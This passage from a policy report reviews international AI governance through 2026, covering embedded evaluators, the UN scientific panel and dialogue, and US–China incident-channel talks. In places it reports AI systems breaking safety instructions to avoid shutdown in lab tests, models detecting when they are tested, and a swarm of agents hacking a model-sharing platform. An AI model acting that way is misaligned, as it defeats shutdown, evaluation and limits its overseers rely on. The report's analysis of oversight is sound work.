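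Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for voluntarily inviting credible evaluators, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's September promise. That conclusion seems right, though the programme is still an improvement on June, when METR needed the company's approval to publish at all. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. That right gives OpenAI some reason to use its powers sparingly.

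How to pay evaluators is a separate problem. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture to supply another team of embedded evaluators, though the company acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

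Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but it has a business group that sells services built on Anthropic's models, so a damning report could hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

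## The United Nations as a convener, 2023–2026

The governments that hosted the AI summits chose their guests, but a UN process is open to all 193 member states. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, Guterres presented the UN as an "inclusive, equitable and universal platform" for coordinating AI governance, according to UN News' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023). By 2026 the UN had a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting that every member could attend. Neither can make rules, and the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

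### The advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

A week before Bletchley, Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then a junior minister in the Spanish government, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. The group could work quickly because governments did not negotiate its text. It published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

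The group recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund to help poorer countries and a small AI office inside the UN. It did not ask for an agency like the IAEA, though it thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Panel a direct product of the group's work.

Governments accepted the panel and the dialogue that same month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. They left open who would choose the scientists and whether the dialogue should produce an agreed text. The General Assembly settled those questions on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote.

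### What governments fought over

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the main disputes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted a limited way for governments to guide the Panel's administration, and a bigger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence.

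Both sides had a reasonable case. Governments help choose the questions that the UN's climate panel studies, so a small country has some chance of getting scientists to look at its problems. But a government that can guide a panel's administration can also delay a finding it dislikes.

The bargaining is visible in successive drafts. The June version of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) differs from the United Nations draft of 17 July and from the final resolution on several important points:

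| Issue | June draft | July draft | Final resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Candidates encouraged to disclose them | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
| Nominations by governments | "Due consideration" | Not mentioned | "Due consideration" |
| Limits on membership | None | At most two people from one employer or institution; no UN staff | The same, plus at most two of one nationality |
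| Sessions with the General Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |
| Agreed text in 2027 | A chapter in the review of the Compact | A negotiated declaration that companies and others could endorse | "Common understandings" reached through consultations among governments |

The provision for governments to nominate candidates was removed in July and restored in August. Developing countries could count its return as a success, although giving nominations "due consideration" does not oblige the Secretary-General to choose any of the nominees.

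According to Oweke, almost everyone agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies. The resolution protects that independence mainly through disclosure. Candidates must declare their financial, professional and personal interests and keep the declaration up to date, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish it. It also sets no rule about when a member with a conflict of interest should step aside. The resolution encourages companies, among others, to donate towards the Panel's work. Those donations must be public, so outsiders could at least see whether a developer was helping to pay for an assessment of its own products.

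Governments wanted to protect the Panel from UN influence as well. They expected UN staff to handle logistics and stay out of the science, and they did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the Secretary-General's technology office, to run the whole secretariat. The resolution instead spreads the support work across the UN system.

The July plan for a negotiated declaration would have given the Dialogue a much clearer product, but governments replaced it with a looser task and removed the invitation for companies and civil society to endorse the result. They also tightened the exclusion of military AI. The United Nations draft of 24 June described the resolution as focusing on non-military AI, while the final text restricts all activities of the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military uses. The Panel can therefore assess a model that analyses satellite images for farmers,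 but not an army's use of the same model to pick targets.

### Choosing the 40 experts

According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, Guterres said that three UN bodies (the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies) reviewed the candidates independently before he recommended 40. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Their three-year terms run until February 2029.

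The American diplomat Lauren Lovelace told the Assembly that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. This objection does not fit the Panel well, since the Panel has no authority over AI and its mandate is to summarise research without recommending policies. Lovelace's complaint about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members is stronger. The resolution required a public call with published criteria, but officials cut the list from 2,600 names to 40.

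The members come from 37 countries, according to the list in their first report. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, the most the resolution allows, and eight members are from African countries. By comparison, American companies hold ten of the 15 seats on the World Economic Forum's AI steering committee.

By Oweke's count, four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. None of the four is American; the Panel's two American members are both university professors. The nationality limit therefore does not restrict the influence of American companies, and the limit of two people per employer would still allow many companies to have a seat.

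The four Panel members who work for companies cannot dictate a report to the other 36, and they know things about large models that few professors can learn from outside. The bigger worry is that they might leave things out. Oweke points out that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. Members serve in a personal capacity, but those who work for a company still have to consider their employer.

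### How the Panel differs from the climate panel

The Panel must publish one summary report a year and can add short thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. It elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first two are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

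The resolution leaves most other procedures undefined, including how the Panel should review drafts, settle disagreements and adopt its own rules. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and accepted a vague text out of expediency. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary, a meeting of all member governments, that decides such matters. The AI Panel has no equivalent, so its members have had to work out many of the rules while writing their first report.

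Governments also have no right to approve what the AI Panel publishes, whereas the climate panel's summary needs their line-by-line approval. The AI Panel's co-chairs only have to hear governments' views in the General Assembly. As with the International AI Safety Report, this lets the scientists write more freely but makes their findings easier for governments to ignore.

The speed of AI progress is the best argument for the AI Panel's method. Its first report cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, systems could complete tasks roughly three to six times as long by the next report, ten months later. Over a six-year climate assessment cycle, even the slower rate would mean more than a thousandfold increase. The trend is unlikely to hold that steadily for six years, but even a much slower one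 would justify a yearly report.

The thematic briefs come out faster still, and they get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. One released on 22 November 2026 covers countries' ability to test AI themselves. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports the brief's finding that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. This work is especially useful for the UN to do because developers have little commercial reason to test safety filters in languages with few paying customers.

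### The first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The Panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI's abilities. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need good evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time they have it.

The Panel describes AI's benefits at length. More than three million researchers use the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, and AI-run chemistry laboratories have sped up the discovery of materials more than tenfold. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, though far fewer of them live in poorer countries than in richer ones.

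Its account of the risks starts with harm that has already happened. Criminals use AI in cyberattacks, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse have become more common online. Researchers have linked chatbots that flatter users and agree with everything they write to severe mental health incidents, including deaths.

The Panel is also worried about losing control of AI agents. No scientific method can guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions, and in laboratory tests some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

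Most countries, including many rich ones, cannot assess frontier models themselves. The Panel found dozens of governance instruments in use, but few that include a way to measure whether they work. This criticism applies to most pledges and principles that governments and companies have adopted since 2019.

The preliminary report contains little that would surprise a reader of the International AI Safety Report from five months earlier. Bengio worked on both, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The Panel's main advantage is political. The General Assembly created it and appointed its members, including scientists from Russia, Iran and Israel, so a government that distrusts Western institutes has less reason to dismiss its findings.

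The members describe the text as a "broad consensus" and do not expect everyone to endorse every point. The co-chairs were more forceful in their own statements. Ressa said in the United Nations (2026) press release that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". That is close to a political judgement, and a government looking for bias could cite it against the report, even though the report avoids such language.

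### Two days in Geneva

The Panel presented its report on 6 July at the first session of the Dialogue in Geneva. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the two-day meeting. It drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. GDN Online reported that organisers did not intend the meeting to produce a treaty.

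Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This cannot be literally true, because UNESCO's 193 members adopted its AI Recommendation in 2021. But many of the 111 had probably never sent a delegation to a meeting devoted to governing AI, so the Dialogue was a change for them.

Companies, researchers and campaign groups could send written contributions, attend, and speak in their own plenary segment. They could also apply to co-chair a thematic discussion, though the United Nations wanted senior representatives for that role. There were no votes for governments or other participants to take part in.

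The schedule left little time for speeches. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists two hours for governments on the first morning, then one hour for everyone else. Divided equally, this would have given 60 ministers two minutes each and 1,000 other organisations less than four seconds each. Two of the four thematic discussions then ran at the same time, making it difficult for a country with a single AI specialist to follow both.

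Most groups therefore had to rely on their written submissions. Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* reports that governments' submissions put capacity-building first, while those from most other groups, including companies, put safety first. Many governments want data centres and trained staff before they write rules for systems they cannot yet use. Companies' emphasis on safety is harder to interpret, since a company can support safety in a submission and still oppose a particular safety law.

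In January the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against two days of scripted national statements. The thematic discussions made the meeting more varied than that. But it had thousands of participants and lasted only two days, so the organisers could collect opinions far more easily than they could change them.

### What the Co-Chairs recorded

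The Co-Chairs published their summary in September. It describes four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out. Participants broadly agreed that:

- AI could do a great deal for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build skills as well as gaining access to the technology;
- large gaps in computing power, data and expertise determine which countries benefit, and closing them will take sustained investment;
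- human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life;
- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Hardly any government would object to these points in public, which limits the value of the agreement. The second point would be expensive to act on, but the summary does not specify who would pay. The summary is also the Co-Chairs' own account of the discussion, and governments did not negotiate it.

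According to the summary, quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". This means governments had not agreed on what AI governance should cover, what should come first or which bodies should do it, which is most of what a negotiator would need to settle.

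Campaign groups wanted more specific commitments. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, some asked the Co-Chairs to include "red lines" against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that applies lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. They also wanted companies to check for human rights harm before releasing a system. None of the red lines appears among the four areas of convergence. The one on lethal force would have been difficult to include because military AI is outside the Dialogue's mandate.

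Other complaints were about the process. The day after the Dialogue, 180 people met for a separate event at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, according to *Governing AI Together* (2026) by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, rights groups, investors and academics. The Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports calls for more transparency about how organisers shaped the agenda and used the submissions. Participants also wanted affected communities to have more than a symbolic part.

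The complaint about submissions seems fair and would be easy to fix. A group that worked on a paper for weeks cannot tell whether the work changed anything unless the organisers explain how they chose what to use. They could publish a list of the main proposals with a sentence on why each did or did not reach the programme.

Critics mostly wanted to improve the Dialogue, not end it. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity while other places for international cooperation are shrinking. This view helps explain why groups with little influence over the outcome keep sending people.

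### Rival agencies and the ITU

Several UN agencies were working on AI before the Dialogue existed. The most active has been the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates radio frequencies and telecommunications standards. It has run the AI for Good summit in Geneva since 2017.

The ITU also ran an event with a similar name, the AI Governance Dialogue. It organised the July 2025 edition with 53 other UN entities. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) gives a total of more than 10,000 participants from around 170 countries. Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025) gives over 9,000, up from 1,500 a year earlier, with 76% from developing countries. These totals may include people who came for the wider AI for Good summit. Even so, the ITU could attract a large and varied crowd without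 a new mandate from the General Assembly.

That meeting produced "Ten Pillars for AI Governance". The ITU then suggested in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that the pillars could be a valuable input to the UN's new Dialogue. This was a sensible way to avoid starting from nothing, but it would also have given one agency early influence over the agenda.

Oweke describes much sharper competition behind the scenes. He says that as donor money shrinks, UN bodies fight over mandates, lobby governments to strengthen their own roles and weaken those of other agencies, and give advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. He saw these negotiations from the developing countries' side, and the agencies would probably describe their behaviour differently. But they have a clear incentive to compete, because the resolution gives the Panel and the Dialogue no new money from the UN's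 regular budget, so the offices that support them have to use existing resources or find donors.

The four-office secretariat is a compromise between these agencies. It uses the ITU's technical staff and UNESCO's work on ethics, and no single agency controls the Dialogue. But four offices may have to agree before it can act. A small country looking for help with AI can still receive separate offers from several UN bodies, each with its own forms and meetings.

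Holding the first session beside the ITU's summit saved delegates a second trip to Geneva. The next session will be in New York, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. Every member state has diplomats in New York, which makes attendance easier for small countries, but those diplomats usually cover many subjects and may know little about AI.

### New York and the 2027 review

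The second session of the Dialogue is due on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair it, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in time for the meeting.

The new Co-Chairs have a harder task than the old ones. They must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. Companies and civil society can contribute ideas, but the agreement will be among governments only. The resolution does not define a common understanding or specify what should happen if governments fail to reach one.

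A useful common understanding on incident reporting, for example, would define a serious incident and name an office in each country to receive reports from other governments. Texts that need broad agreement tend to lose such details, as the summit pledges did. The Co-Chairs also have only about six and a half months between their appointment and the meeting.

Their result will go to a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The General Assembly can also use that review to decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue on their present terms. The June 2025 draft required a review of both bodies, but the final resolution makes it optional. Governments that dislike the Panel's findings can try to narrow its mandate at that point, and those that want a stronger body can try to add rules of procedure or a budget.

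### Guterres's framework

Before the review, Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. There, a day before his speech to the Security Council, Guterres asked governments to develop his risk-management framework "within the next year", as Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) reports.

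The framework would include common testing, independent oversight, basic transparency requirements, and help for countries that cannot do this work alone. Guterres also wants developers to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Much of this resembles what companies promised in Seoul, but governments would set a common minimum.

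His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the plan more modestly, as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", Gill said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). He cited World Bank figures to show how much some countries need the help: high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

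Gill's version is much easier to agree on, but without a treaty or national laws, independent overseers could examine only what a company chose to show them. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI already work under that limit. Countries with enough market power could require more access by law, and a small country could then rely on tests carried out elsewhere.

Mottley wanted more control than that. She agreed that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a model in an emergency. She would make this a condition of buying the product. A large company could decline to sell to a country of fewer than 300,000 people, so the condition would be much more credible if many small states imposed it together. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, similarly argued by video that companies should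 have to accept common safety principles before they can enter a market.

The organisers did not plan a negotiated outcome for the summit and left out military AI. It ended with a Call to Action for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share. The United States was due to send a senior diplomat, and organisers expected Chinese experts to attend, but neither country has committed to Guterres's timetable.

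Political interest in AI has grown. Gill said that 135 leaders raised AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. However, leaders who mention AI in a speech do not necessarily want the UN to oversee it.

### Who comes after Guterres

Guterres said he would advise his successor that humanity must control AI properly to keep control of its world. That successor, still unknown in early December 2026, will inherit the November 2027 deadline.

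A candidate for Secretary-General needs at least nine votes in the 15-member Security Council and no veto from a permanent member. In the tenth informal poll, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes in favour and four against, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Two of the four against came from permanent members, either of which could block her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates and Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana had eight votes each. By 4 December the Council had still not agreed on a candidate, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* (Massoud, 2026) notes that the UN Charter does not cover what happens if the Council fails to choose anyone.

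A delay would not stop the Panel or the Dialogue, because both have their own chairs and the backing of a General Assembly resolution. The proposed framework is more vulnerable because no resolution supports it yet. A successor who owes the job partly to the United States and China may also be reluctant to start by pressing them for oversight of their leading AI companies.

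## Rival blocs and the US–China channel, 2024–2026

The UN has to work with every government, so countries with firm views on AI have also made smaller arrangements with partners they chose. European governments led talks on a human-rights treaty, and China founded an organisation for AI cooperation. The United States rejected global rules but agreed with China to set up a line for warning each other of AI incidents.

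### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated their AI convention between 2022 and 2024 with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. China did not take part. The convention's stated purpose was to ensure that existing standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law still apply to the use of AI.

Companies, campaign groups and academics sent 68 representatives as observers. They could comment but not vote, and from early 2023 they were excluded from the group that drafted the text. The news site Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for closed drafting to keep its negotiating positions private.

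The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies, as the EU wanted, or only public bodies, as the United States wanted. Under the compromise, governments must apply the treaty's rules to their own use of AI and that of contractors acting for them. They must also address the risks from other companies' AI, but each government can choose how. The treaty's provisions on transparency and the right to challenge a decision therefore apply directly when a welfare office uses AI to reject a claim, but if a bank uses the same software to reject a loan, the customer's protection depends on what the government chose.

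The treaty excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, and it lets governments exempt national security work. It imposes no fines. Governments report to one another on what they have done.

Only the EU had ratified the treaty by October 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member countries. The treaty takes effect about three months after the last of the four, so even if all of them came in December, it would not take effect until April 2027.

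This is slow for a text that gives governments so much freedom. The United States signed under President Biden, and nothing in the Trump administration's policy suggests it will ratify.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Chinese government wanted WAICO to share technology, help poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure, and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. It said the organisation would support the UN's work.

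A year later, 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement. Asia Times (2026) reports that China's 28 partners came mainly from the Global South. Many of these countries cannot afford American models or buy enough advanced chips, so training and cheap technology are good reasons to join. China's AI companies would gain customers, and China would gain allies when governments discuss standards. None of the announced aims would let WAICO stop a member from building or selling a dangerous model.

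According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators went further and claimed that Washington asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. The timing does not fit this claim well, because Trump and Xi Jinping had already discussed such talks in May, two months before the signing in Shanghai.

### Washington's objections to global rules

In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct that did not fit American values, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

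Trump's own argument has mostly been about China. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that he resisted calls to slow AI development because a slowdown would help China catch up. Before meeting Xi in Washington on 24 September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (Business Standard, 2026).

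Trump's language softened in November. Reuters reported early in the month that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That day he also told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

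The two November statements are less contradictory than they look. American officials fear that a global rule would bind American companies while Chinese companies ignored it. An agreement with China could at least restrain both. But Trump said that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant, so his statement is compatible with almost any policy, including his existing one.

### Talks in Geneva and Beijing

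American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, had predicted that China would complain about export controls and that the United States would raise China's use of AI in human rights abuses. It advised both sides to move quickly to subjects where their interests overlapped, such as standards for testing models.

Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to the US–China AI talks to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The talks made no meaningful progress.

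Biden and Xi reached one agreement in Lima that November, affirming that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was useful to have on record, but it required little change from either country, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine launch a missile. It has no verification and does not cover AI that analyses radar warnings or recommends a response. A leader with only a few minutes to decide might simply follow such a recommendation.

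Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026, but accounts of the result differ. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two countries agreed to start a new round of safety talks. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that the two countries discussed a dialogue but did not formalise it. Both accounts could be right if the leaders agreed in principle and left the arrangements to officials. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the meeting moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments.

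Singer argued just before the Beijing meeting that the chances were better than in 2024, because China had begun to take extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab had run tests for such risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's. Former American officials told Chow that the meetings would also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China could expect to learn similar things about the United States, which is one reason both sides may send people who say very little.

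### The September agreement

On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output, and China called the accusation groundless. Twelve days later Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

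China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This made officials who negotiate tariffs responsible for discussing AI safety too. They have the authority and regular contact to reach an agreement, but they may be tempted to use safety as a bargaining chip, and a trade dispute could interrupt the talks.

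After Xi's visit to Washington, the US and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting due in November. They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The two sides also described the subject of the dialogue differently. The White House announced that both had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) kept the term "artificial intelligence". The difference could affect which incidents are reported through the channel. Even a small, outdated model can shut down a hospital's computers, but an official who thought the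 channel was only for superintelligence might not report such an incident.

### What November produced

In a speech on 10 November, before the next meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

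Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two leaders met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The article mentions neither minimum guardrails nor the incident channel. The only joint outcome it reports is a decision to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship.

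The evidence for the guardrails is Trump's description of a private conversation, and the headline that the leaders had "agreed" on them overstates what he told NBC. Still, the meeting kept the two leaders discussing the subject, which has some value after the September accusations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

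### What an incident channel needs

The US and Chinese governments already have a leaders' hotline and a defence telephone link. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, argues that these fall short on speed, technical expertise, agreed procedures and resilience. For example, an official who answers the defence link at night may not know whether unusual network traffic comes from a spy agency or a faulty AI agent.

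A new channel would first need a definition of an incident. The recommendations give three examples: an autonomous system that malfunctions, criminals or other non-state actors who steal and spread a frontier model, and a compromised AI system that attacks infrastructure in several countries. Other cases would be harder to classify. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The attack might not count under a definition based on threats to national security, because nobody stole a frontier model or cut off a city's electricity, but it clearly would under one based on loss of control. A broad definition would produce many unimportant alerts, but a narrow one would let a government decide, under pressure and with incomplete facts, that it had nothing to report.

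Each country would also need named contacts who are available at all hours and can reach the companies. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from Washington after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Because officials may refuse to answer, the contacts should probably be technical staff who can confirm facts without first getting permission from an angry leader.

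The time limit is hard to meet because companies usually have the information before governments do. In 2024, Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, described a scenario in which the two countries might have only minutes to stop a misbehaving AI system. Even California's 24-hour deadline for the most urgent reports would be far too slow in that scenario. A deadline between governments cannot help much until national laws make companies report at least as quickly. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts that the governments would use the proposed mechanism effectively. Lim and Kok also name the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap.

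Governments could deal with part of this by asking for two reports. The first, due within an hour of the government learning of an incident, would cover only what is happening and whether it is intentional. The second could give details a few days later.

Both sides also need protection against misuse of what they disclose. An American warning that a model had found an unrepaired flaw in banking software would help Chinese banks, but it could help Chinese hackers too. The first message could identify the systems under attack and the addresses the attack is coming from, but leave out how the model broke in. For talks about testing, Singer similarly proposes sharing methods for finding dangerous behaviour, but not specialist biological knowledge or the prompts that extract sensitive data from models. The governments could also promise not to use an alert as grounds for sanctions, although neither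 could enforce it.

A sender could abuse the channel too. If China found American government hackers inside its power grid, Washington could claim that an AI agent had escaped. China would want logs from the company, and the United States would be reluctant to hand them over. Repeated false claims would soon make honest warnings hard to believe.

The two countries do not need to trust each other in general for any of this. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism only requires them to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, and the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that talks need mutual self-interest rather than trust. Both are right about the first few alerts, but the countries would need some trust to keep using the channel, and it would build up as warnings turned out to be true.

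### How close the 1963 hotline comes

Commentators often compare the channel to the Moscow–Washington hotline. Both ask little of either government, but they would work quite differently.

| | Hotline of 1963 | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the facts | Governments, about their own forces | Often a private company |
| Who uses it | National leaders | Technical staff at first |
| Time to respond | Often hours | Possibly minutes |
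| What a message may reveal | A leader's intentions | A weakness that nobody has repaired |
| Progress | In service about ten weeks after the agreement | No public operating rules eight weeks after the agreement |

A better precedent came in 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they agreed to open risk reduction centres in both capitals, staffed at all hours to exchange set types of notification. Most notifications were routine, so the staff knew the procedures and one another before a crisis. An AI channel would benefit from the same practice, perhaps through monthly exchanges about minor incidents.

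### Chips as a supplier restriction

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, saying that China was using such chips to modernise its armed forces. The restrictions depend on a few suppliers. Almost all the best AI chips use American designs, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest details. The Netherlands and Japan added their own limits on chip-making equipment in 2023.

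These rules had a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia chips could rent them in a data centre abroad and use them over the internet. The US government announced new restrictions on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if the data centre will supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

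The word "significant" will be hard to apply. A developer that needed 9,600 of the newer chips for a 10²⁶-operation training run could rent 960 from each of ten data centres through ten companies, and no single contract would look like a frontier project. Splitting the work would slow the training, but officials would have to link the ten companies to detect the project. The rule could still badly disrupt honest customers' plans. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost overseas computing completely.

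Nuclear and chip export controls both cover scarce equipment that few countries can make, and both rely on national export licences. But customers can use chips remotely from another continent, while a buyer must take delivery of nuclear material to use it. Chips also go out of date within a few years, whereas centrifuges remain useful for decades, so a supplier can slow a rival by withholding each new generation of chips.

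The bigger difference is that a country can usually buy a foreign reactor if it accepts IAEA inspections, but no set of safety rules or inspections would entitle a Chinese company to the best American chips. When Trump offered an exception in December 2025, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, he asked for a 25% share of the revenue in return.

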